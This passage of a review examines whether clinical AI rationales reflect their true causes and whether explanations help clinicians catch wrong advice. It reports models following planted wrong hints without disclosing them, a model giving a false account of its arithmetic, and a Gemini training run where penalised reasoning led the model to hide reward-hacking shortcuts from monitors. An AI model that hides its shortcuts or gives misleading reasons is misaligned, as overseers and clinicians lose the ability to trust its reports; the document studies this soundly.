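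A convincing study would randomly assign each clinician's visits to be documented with or without an AI scribe, record every visit, and compare the signed notes with the recordings. Reviewers would apply one published standard to all the notes, without knowing which ones a scribe had drafted, and report invented statements separately from omissions. Lukac's trial shows that researchers can randomize scribes on a large scale, but an audit of the notes is still missing.

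## Do a clinical AI's stated reasons reflect what produced its answer?

To test whether an AI's rationale reflects what produced its answer, researchers delete a fact the rationale cites (the removal test) or add a cue that might sway the answer (the hint test), then run the case again.

### Removing a cited fact

Suppose an AI system recommends an ultrasound for the invented patient with calf pain and cites the swelling, the tenderness and the flight. An auditor deletes the flight from the input, runs the case again and notes whether the recommendation changes. She then restores the flight and repeats the test for the swelling and then the tenderness.

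removal score = cited facts whose deletion changes the answer / all cited facts

If the recommendation changes only when she deletes the swelling, the score is 1/3, or 33%.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They used ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, all since replaced by newer models. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each quoting the words in the question that it relied on. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked the question again.

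The answer changed after only 10% of these removals for ChatGPT, 11% for Gemini and 12% for Claude. The researchers also calculated how often a removal made a right answer wrong or corrected a wrong one.

| Model | Questions right at first | Removals that spoiled a right answer | Removals that corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 of 100 | 5% | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 of 100 | 11% | 14% |
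| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89 of 100 | 9% | 22% |

Removals harmed more answers than they improved, and accuracy fell for all three models. Afolabi and colleagues conclude the opposite and treat it as a sign that the rationales were unfaithful, but the two percentages are shares of very different groups. ChatGPT had 92 right answers and only eight wrong ones, so with one removal per question, we would expect it to lose about 4.6 right answers and gain about 2.5. Claude would lose nearly five for each one it gained.

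The 10% figure may also be too low, because a deleted clue can still appear elsewhere in the question. One question described a six-month-old boy with silver hair and repeated infections. The researchers deleted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the model lost almost no information because the next sentence still said he had been in hospital several times for bacterial infections.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on 150 MedQA questions with six other models, including two built for medicine. Each model cited five clinical concepts, such as "cardiac anomalies", and the researchers removed each one from the question in turn. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary to the answer. That share was lower for right answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). The researchers suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts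 and then justify them with plausible medical language.

### Would the answer have changed anyway?

A language model can give different answers to the same question because its output usually involves some randomness. The removal test counts any changed answer as an effect of the deletion, so it can wrongly include changes caused by this randomness.

Suppose that deleting a clue has no effect, and that the model gives the same answer to an easy question 98% of the time. Two runs will then differ about 4% of the time (2 × 0.98 × 0.02). If the model gives one answer to a hard question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, two runs will differ 48% of the time. The hard question would get a removal score about 12 times as high, even though no clue mattered. Models are also more often wrong on hard questions, so chance alone could produce higher scores for wrong answers.

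Bolla and colleagues' results suggest this is a serious problem. They had GPT-4o-mini reword each question while keeping the clinical details, then checked whether each model changed its answer.

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% |
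| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept. Rewording is an imperfect comparison, since it alters more of the text than a removal does, and GPT-4o-mini may have accidentally changed some clinical details. But because so many answers changed with nothing removed, we can't take 23.3% as the share of concepts that were necessary. The removals probably did affect DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, whose answers changed more than twice as often after a removal as after a rewording.

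The worked example in the paper has the same weakness. The question is about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and one of the concepts GPT-4o-mini cited was DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. The researchers count this concept as necessary because removing it changed the answer. But the model had inferred the syndrome, which does not appear in their summary of the question, so it is unclear what they removed. One of the three rewordings of the question also changed the answer.

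Removal scores were highest on questions where a model's answers varied most over ten identical runs. MedGemma's score was 90% on the questions where it was least consistent, while MiniMax's was 4% on those where it was most consistent. Bolla and colleagues infer that a model that always gives the same answer may be relying on a stable shortcut. A simpler explanation is that unstable answers tend to change whether or not anything is removed. Rerunning each unchanged question and subtracting the changes that occur anyway would help separate the two explanations.

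Other evidence also suggests that models use shortcuts on medical exams. Afolabi and colleagues cite Bedi and colleagues (2025), who replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". Every model's accuracy fell substantially, which suggests that the models had partly been recognising familiar answers. However, the changed questions are also harder, because the model has to rule out every other option.

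Bolla and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with each other. On average, two models chose the same answer 81.2% of the time, but only 8.8% of the concepts either model cited were cited by both. (If each cites five concepts and they have one in common, the overlap is one in nine, or 11%.) The researchers warn that agreement on an answer doesn't show that two models reached it for the same reasons.

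The warning is sensible, but the 8.8% figure is weak support for it. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its own lists of concepts overlapped by only 2.7% to 14.3%, depending on the model. The comparison probably treats "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" as different concepts, so it may be measuring differences in wording. Two models can also cite different facts and both be right, if each fact is enough to support the answer.

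### When each clue is enough

Suppose an AI system recommends an ultrasound whenever the input mentions at least one of three clues: a swollen calf, a tender calf or a recent long flight. The patient has all three. The system checks for each clue and cites each in its rationale, so the rationale is faithful. An auditor then starts deleting clues from the input.

| Deleted | Clues left | Recommendation |
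|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | Ultrasound |
| Any one clue | 2 | Ultrasound |
| Any two clues | 1 | Ultrasound |
| All three clues | 0 | No ultrasound |

Removing any one clue doesn't change the recommendation, so the removal score is 0 out of 3, even though the system used all three. A system that recommends an ultrasound for everyone with leg pain, and mentions the clues only because they sound medical, would also score 0. The auditor can tell the two systems apart by removing all three clues together, because only the first system will change its recommendation.

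Medical exam questions often have this kind of redundancy because their writers include several findings that point to the same diagnosis. The steps outside the 10% that Afolabi and colleagues report may therefore also have influenced the answer. They acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on each step's influence, and they propose removing several together.

Redundancy could also help explain why Bolla and colleagues found lower scores for right answers. When five findings all point to one disease, a model is more likely to get the answer right and less likely to change it after losing one of them.

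The same problem arises inside a model, which may have several ways of reaching an answer. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lanham and colleagues (2023), who deleted steps from a model's written reasoning rather than facts from the question. When they deleted "144 = 12 × 12" from its explanation of the square root of 144, the model still answered 12. It may have remembered the answer. Barez and colleagues treat such a step as causally irrelevant, but that standard seems too strict. It would also make each of the three clues in the ultrasound example irrelevant, although together they are the whole reason for the recommendation.

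Testing every combination is practical for a short rationale. Five cited facts require 31 tests, compared with five if each fact is deleted only on its own, but ten facts require 1,023. The auditor can then divide the credit for the recommendation among the facts. In the ultrasound example, she would consider every order in which the three clues could be deleted. The recommendation changes only when the last clue is deleted, and each clue is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit. This share is called a Shapley value, a concept from game theory. Afolabi and colleagues mention SHAP, a widely used method for estimating it.

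Deleting enough of a case will probably change the answer because too little is left to diagnose. An auditor who removes the cited facts together should therefore also test, separately, what happens when she removes the same number of uncited facts. If the answer changes just as often, the cited facts had no special importance.

Barez and colleagues warn that an answer may also change because heavily edited text is unlike anything the model would normally encounter. Afolabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which redaction gave similar results to other ways of hiding text, but they accept that their method may have affected the results.

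Even a well-controlled removal test shows only whether a fact mattered, not whether it mattered for the stated reason. The stated reason might be that sitting still on a long flight slows the blood in the legs, while the system might instead have learned that case reports mentioning flights usually end in a clot. Deleting the flight would change the recommendation either way. The test also can't find causes missing from the rationale, because the auditor deletes only the facts cited there.

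### Adding a hint

To find out whether rationales leave out causes, researchers add one that they know about. They first ask a question normally and record the answer. Next, they add a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", where B is wrong, and ask again. If the answer moves to B, they check whether the rationale mentions the hint. This gives two rates:

influence = answers that move to the hinted option / all questions with a hint

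disclosure = moved answers whose rationale mentions the hint / all moved answers

Disclosure rates should include only the answers that a hint changed, because a rationale need not mention a hint that made no difference. Afolabi and colleagues also tried a subtler cue, showing the models three example questions whose right answer was always B. The models then wrongly chose B at most 2% of the time. Their rationales never mentioned the pattern, but this omission was not a fault because the pattern had almost no effect. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues had used a similar trick on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Those models never mentioned the pattern either, which made their explanations misleading because the pattern had affected their answers.

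An explicit wrong hint had a large effect on the three newer models.

| Model | Right without a hint | Right with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | Almost never |

Afolabi and colleagues calculated the last column from all the questions with a wrong hint, including those where the model ignored it. Including those questions makes little difference for Claude, since about 41 of the 80 rationales that accompanied a hinted answer mentioned the hint. Mentioning the hint could warn a reader, but Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it.

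Claude never mentioned the hint when it was right. This is weaker evidence against its explanations than it seems, because Claude could already answer most of the questions correctly without the hint, which changed only 11 answers.

These results are stronger evidence of unfaithful rationales than the removal scores. Random variation can't plausibly explain accuracy drops of 65 to 74 percentage points, and the rationales from two of the three models hardly ever mentioned the hint. An automatic search for phrases such as "based on the hint" may have missed some subtle mentions, but its results agreed with the researchers' own reading of a sample.

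However, the test doesn't show how often a nurse's "?clot" would sway a clinical system. A statement that B is the correct answer is a much stronger cue. Following it may be reasonable, since the user could know the answer, but that wouldn't excuse presenting the answer as the result of independent medical reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues tested only explicit hints and suggest trying ambiguous and contradictory ones. They also mention a 2025 benchmark by Ji and colleagues, with seven kinds of hint, on which no model combined strong performance with safe handling of the hints.

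Disclosure rates also depend on how researchers run the test. Barez and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of the model DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues found that it acknowledged hints about 39% of the time, while Chua and Evans found 59%. In the second study, DeepSeek-V3, an older model not trained in step-by-step reasoning, mentioned hints only 7% of the time. This comparison within one study is better evidence that reasoning training helps than a comparison between studies would be. Barez and colleagues also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness. A model that discloses every hint may also still give false reasons for everything else.

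Readers' ratings can't replace these tests. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians to rate the three models' replies to 30 patients' questions from an online forum. They describe the ratings as a measure of faithfulness, but a physician who reads a reply can judge only whether it makes sense. The average scores for logical consistency were 4.10 out of 5 for ChatGPT, 4.06 for Claude and 4.02 for Gemini, although Claude had disclosed wrong hints far more often than the other two. The two results are not directly comparable because the forum questions were a different task.

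Little of this research uses anything like a real patient's record. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews the available methods and calls faithfulness the weakest area. Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical removal study, which used multiple-choice questions. They may have missed some work, since one person screened the sources and they kept no complete search log. They also cite Alaa and colleagues, who found that a model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real cases. Faithfulness on exam questions could also be a weak predictor of faithfulness on real cases.

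### Does written reasoning explain the answer?

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation of a model's answer without checking it. Besides the hint tests, they point to errors that models correct without saying so. For example, a model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in a later step. A reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's, so the model must have done some of its computation outside those steps.

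Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the sum with a more exact calculation. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. This explanation was false, but the model gave it after answering, so it is weaker evidence about steps that a model writes first and then uses to reach an answer.

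Language models are built to process many pieces of information in parallel, while a written explanation presents one sequence of steps. Barez and colleagues argue that such a sequence can capture at most one of the many routes to an answer, so it will often omit important causes. They acknowledge that most of the evidence about these internal processes comes from smaller models.

Emmons and colleagues (2025), among others, reply that written reasoning can be informative when a task is too hard to do without it. A person can recall 6 × 7, but most people need paper to multiply 347 by 586, and their working shows how they got the answer. Similarly, if a model can't solve a problem without writing intermediate steps, those steps are part of how it reaches the answer, so someone who reads them sees at least some of that process.

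A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that it could reveal when models were cheating on tasks during training. A monitor can catch the cheating if the reasoning mentions it, even if the reasoning omits other influences on the answer.

The medical experiments provide little evidence about this reply, because their questions were probably too easy. The models that Afolabi and colleagues tested got about 90% right while writing only a few short steps, and they might have done as well without writing any. Researchers could check by asking the same questions with no reasoning allowed. If accuracy fell from 90% to 50%, the written steps would clearly matter for many of the answers, but if it stayed at 90%, the steps might have no effect on the answers.

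Bolla and colleagues found higher removal scores on harder questions. MiniMax, for example, scored 38% on the hardest questions and 4% on the easiest. This is weak support for the reply, because answers to hard questions also vary more by chance, and the hardest group had only 23 questions. The researchers also deleted facts from the question, so they did not test whether the models needed their written steps.

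A model may need to write text before it answers without needing what the text says. Barez and colleagues describe work by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved problems they had previously failed after the researchers added meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. The filler gave the models more computation. To find out whether the content matters, a researcher can change it. Suppose a model writes that a patient weighs 60 kg and then calculates a drug dose by weight. If the researcher changes the written weight to 80 kg and the dose rises by a third, the model is using that step. If the dose stays the same, the model is probably getting the weight from somewhere else.

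The two sides disagree less than the title *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* suggests. Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning may help produce the answer in complex tasks, and that researchers should judge its faithfulness task by task. The two sides still disagree about how much a reader may assume before anyone has checked. Barez and colleagues' caution seems right for a routine diagnosis, because the model could probably have answered without writing out its reasoning. The reply is more convincing for a difficult case that requires the model to combine years of records, but Jiang and colleagues report that researchers still need to develop tests of faithfulness for such records.

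Changes in how models work could also weaken the reply. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. The account is third-hand, because TechCrunch relied on The Information. But if models can do more of their hard thinking without writing it down, they will need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks.

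### What happens when training penalises the reasoning?

Developers can also make written reasoning less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task as intended, and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

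Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 by the end, a 26% rise in line with the signs in its solutions. By these percentages, about 11 shortcuts would go unmentioned at the start and about 46 at the end, roughly four times as many. But someone who only counted how often the reasoning discussed shortcuts would think the problem had more than halved.

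In a comparable Google run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The reasoning also remained useful, since the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that models can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while they continue to cheat. Google cites its result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

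Training a model to give faithful reasons is harder than training it to hide bad ones, because the developer first needs a way to recognise the true reasons. Tanneru and colleagues tried penalising inconsistencies in models' reasoning. According to Barez and colleagues, this only partly worked, and on complex problems the models often went back to giving plausible reasons that had not caused the answer.

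Google's accident resembles the old US billing rules, which paid physicians for the examinations they recorded, whether or not they had done them. In both cases, rewards or penalties depended on what was written, and the text became a less accurate record of what had happened. But physicians were paid for adding to the record and made unsupported statements, whereas Google's model was penalised for what it admitted and left things out.

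Medical notes and a model's written reasoning come to change in different ways. A physician knows whether she listened to the lungs, and she can refuse to claim an examination she didn't do. Training changes the model itself, so the model can stop mentioning shortcuts without intending to hide them or knowing that a penalty exists. A note also comes after the examination and can't change it, whereas a model's written reasoning can affect its answer. Penalising talk of shortcuts might therefore have discouraged the shortcuts themselves, but in Google's run the shortcuts apparently became more common.

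## Do explanations help clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

An AI's explanation can be wrong about how the system reached its answer and still protect a patient if it helps the clinician notice that the answer is wrong. To find out how often this happens, researchers give clinicians a mix of right and wrong advice, show explanations to only some of them, and compare their decisions. When someone accepts wrong advice from a machine, researchers call it overreliance, or automation bias.

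### Highlighted X-rays

Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known early experiment in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They showed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to have caused the failure. They assessed two cases without AI and six with AI predictions, three of which came from a systematically biased model. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

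| Advice | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

(The figures for the two models add the reported changes to the 73.0% baseline.)

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points. Adding explanations raised it by only about two points, which could be chance, since the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The explanations may have helped somewhat, but they did not come close to offsetting the drop.

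The explanations did expose the model's fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But clinicians still have to guess what the model inferred from a highlighted bone. A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which should be easier to judge.

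### Reasons in words

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, a model since replaced by much stronger ones. The advice was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

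| Advice | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81.2% to 90.1% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75.0% to 87.7% | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points | 90.8% to 94.0% | 30.4% |

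(The ranges depend on whether the explanation that came with the diagnosis was itself correct.)

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning outscored those who saw only a diagnosis by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct GPT-4's errors, but this is true only compared with the list. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning repeated its diagnosis about as often as those who saw little or no explanation.

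The gain seems to have come from right advice instead. Radiologists accepted right advice slightly more often when they could read the reasoning, and GPT-4 also gave them one more right diagnosis. That extra diagnosis would account for 4.5 points of the 7.2-point gain if radiologists followed it 90% of the time and would otherwise have got the case wrong. The reasoning made no significant difference when the researchers looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. They point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the AI's help mattered most. In a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, radiologists still did better with the reasoning.

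The reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. But only 23 radiologists saw the reasoning, and only four of the diagnoses were wrong, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

The list of five diagnoses did much worse, perhaps because it looks complete, so a radiologist may stop looking for a sixth.

### Reasons with sources

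If explanations help most when readers can check them, linking an answer to its sources should work well. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, software that searches medical texts and shows the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then read CORA's answer and passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their original answer.

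The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The results are more revealing for cases in which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | Physician saw support in at least one passage | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
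| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer in the cited passages almost always rejected it, which is how citations are meant to work. But those who thought a passage supported the wrong answer abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. No passage could have established a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suspect that physicians accepted passages that were about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question.

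The numbers are small, and nobody assigned the support at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so one who already found the answer convincing might have rated the passage as more supportive for that reason, and then switched. No group saw CORA's answers without passages, so we can't tell how much of the overall gain came from the citations and how much came from a second look at the question.

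### Who is misled?

Some trials measure the harm from wrong advice without testing the effect of adding an explanation. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received its unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

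Physicians given unmodified advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice, a gap of 14.0 points after adjustment. If the flawed advice did no harm in the three cases without errors, it lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted the advice, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

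Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested AI help with skin diagnoses on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The help took four forms, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. These were a prediction with the model's confidence, similar images, heat maps, and explanations written by a language model. The lead author says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that lay people showed more automation bias when they read the written explanations, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

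Even trained clinicians don't always know enough to dispute a specialist AI system. *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied glaucoma referrals in primary care. Explanations generated after the prediction increased overreliance on wrong recommendations, and people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone.

### Trust, agreement and accuracy

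Researchers often measure how much clinicians say they trust an AI, or whether they agree with its advice. Neither measure shows whether the clinicians made better decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations significantly increased clinicians' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses, but not their accuracy.

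If all the advice in a study is correct, participants can score well just by agreeing with it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases with correct advice, as its researchers acknowledge, so anything that made participants more likely to follow the advice, including a meaningless explanation, would have raised their scores.

Even a fair average can hide that an explanation helps clinicians when the AI is right and hurts them when it is wrong. Suppose an explanation raises clinicians' accuracy from 85% to 90% when the AI is right, but lowers it from 50% to 40% when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 81.5% to 85%. If it is right half the time, overall accuracy falls from 67.5% to 65%. The same explanation would look helpful in a trial with the first AI and harmful in a trial with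 the second, even though it makes errors harder to catch in both.

Clinicians' impressions do not reliably reveal these effects. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug, and most physicians gave those patients more doses, regardless of the physicians' attitude to AI or how reliable they thought the system was. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they noticed its influence but apparently not whether it helped.

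### Why wrong advice persuades people

Fluent explanations may make readers feel that checking is unnecessary. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people believed plausible explanations without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias in medicine. A direct test would give clinicians the same wrong advice and reasons in polished and clumsy wording. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, which comes fairly close to this, step-by-step reasoning did not clearly make wrong advice more persuasive than a bare diagnosis did. That is evidence against a large effect of fluency, at least among radiologists.

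Researchers have tested a second mechanism, the effort of checking, more directly, though mostly outside medicine. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). This could explain why a long rationale is little help to a busy clinician if she has to reread the whole record to verify it, which may take as much effort as making the diagnosis herself.

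Time pressure may make people hold on to whichever answer they saw or reached first, whether it was the AI's or their own. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two relevant studies. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, people saw the AI's prediction first, and more time helped them move away from a wrong one. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, people decided before seeing the AI's advice, and more time made them more likely to accept it. The participants in both studies were not experts in the task.

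The third explanation is that the reader lacks the knowledge or evidence to dispute what the AI says. Differences between experts and beginners fit this explanation well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build the readers' confidence. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

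But besides knowing more than beginners, experts may also be more willing to disagree or quicker at checking. And even very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong, though they had the images in front of them. Having the evidence is not enough if readers look at it only after being told what they should find.

### What reduced overreliance

One option is to ask clinicians to commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. In one-off decision tasks, such measures have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, according to *AI Watchdog*. But in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, three measures designed to force people to think failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

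Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment shows how making a decision before seeing an AI's recommendation can protect that decision, and the drawbacks of doing so. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other clinicians watched simulated cases of injured children and decided, under time pressure, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, an AI recommendation appeared at the end, and one in four of these recommendations was wrong. Most participants decided before the recommendation appeared, although they didn't have to.

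Clinicians changed only two of the 31 correct decisions they had made before seeing a wrong recommendation. But they also corrected only 15 of the 66 wrong decisions they had made before seeing a correct recommendation. Deciding first apparently made them hard to persuade in either direction.

The physicians in Chanda's study also gave their own answers first, yet they gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong and corrected 110 of 171 wrong answers when it was right. They had no time limit and had passages to read. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but committing to an answer early doesn't reliably protect a clinician from a persuasive explanation later.

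Having clinicians form their own opinion before they see the AI's may do little harm to diagnostic accuracy on average. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared using AI for a first opinion with using it for a second opinion after the clinician's own. Both improved diagnosis over conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), though neither clearly beat the AI working alone.

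Another approach is to show clinicians the evidence without a recommendation, so they have nothing to defer to. In the trauma experiment, some cases came with an organised summary of the patient's information but no advice. The odds of a right decision were 1.26 times those without any AI support (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98), a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a recommendation was added, the odds were 1.80 times those without AI support (1.21 to 2.70). But the difference between the two kinds of support was not significant either, so the experiment does not show that withholding the recommendation led to worse decisions. The study was also small, and clinicians in an emergency have less time to weigh evidence than most.

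The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and flawed advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse without the course. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because all 60 of its physicians had received training.

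Showing the AI's uncertainty could tell clinicians which answers to check, provided the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that language models are poor at flagging answers that shouldn't be trusted. If a model is just as confident when it is wrong, displaying its confidence will make its mistakes more persuasive. The trial by Xu and colleagues compared showing a confidence score with showing other explanations, so it can't isolate what the score added to a plain prediction.

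### Should validation replace explanation?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that common methods of explanation can't assure anyone that a particular decision is safe. They wanted hospitals to rely on rigorous validation instead, meaning tests of how well a system performs. (Ghassemi later worked on the dermatology experiments with Xu.)

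The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case in 2019 by comparing AI to drugs. Physicians prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because good clinical studies show that they help certain patients. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* applies this argument to language models and adds that clinicians may not reject a wrong answer even when its explanation is faithful. It cites a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues on choosing antidepressants, in which some explanations seemed to make clinicians more likely to follow wrong recommendations.

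Most of the trials support the central claim. Explanations did not reliably help clinicians notice wrong advice in any of them. A hospital that bought an untested system because it gave good explanations would be taking a serious risk.

But validation doesn't show a clinician which cases the system gets wrong, and explanations might help with that. If tests show that a system is right for 90% of patients, she still doesn't know whether her patient is one of the other 10%. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* itself warns that good performance on pneumonia scans may not carry over to rarer diseases or different groups of patients. A clinician needs some way to notice that a case is unusual, which average accuracy can't provide.

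Citations can provide some of this information by helping to separate safer answers from riskier ones. For the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought at least one passage supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Explanations also improved accuracy in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, where 76 dermatologists reached 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% with explanations. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

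The clinician's intended role also matters. Spitzer's radiologists did worse than GPT-4 alone, whichever kind of advice they received, and Chanda's physicians did no better than CORA. In experiments like these, a clinician who always accepted the AI's answer would have scored at least as well as one who thought about it, but would have caught none of the AI's errors. Neither validating the AI alone nor measuring the average accuracy of clinicians who use it can show whether they catch its errors. Chanda and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for cases where the clinician and the AI disagree, especially those where the AI is wrong.

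## How should the explanations of clinical AI be audited?

Several rules in the United States and the European Union require developers, hospitals or insurers to explain something about clinical AI. None of those described below specifies a test of whether the AI's stated reasons produced its recommendation, so a hospital that wants to know has to check for itself.

### What do the rules require?

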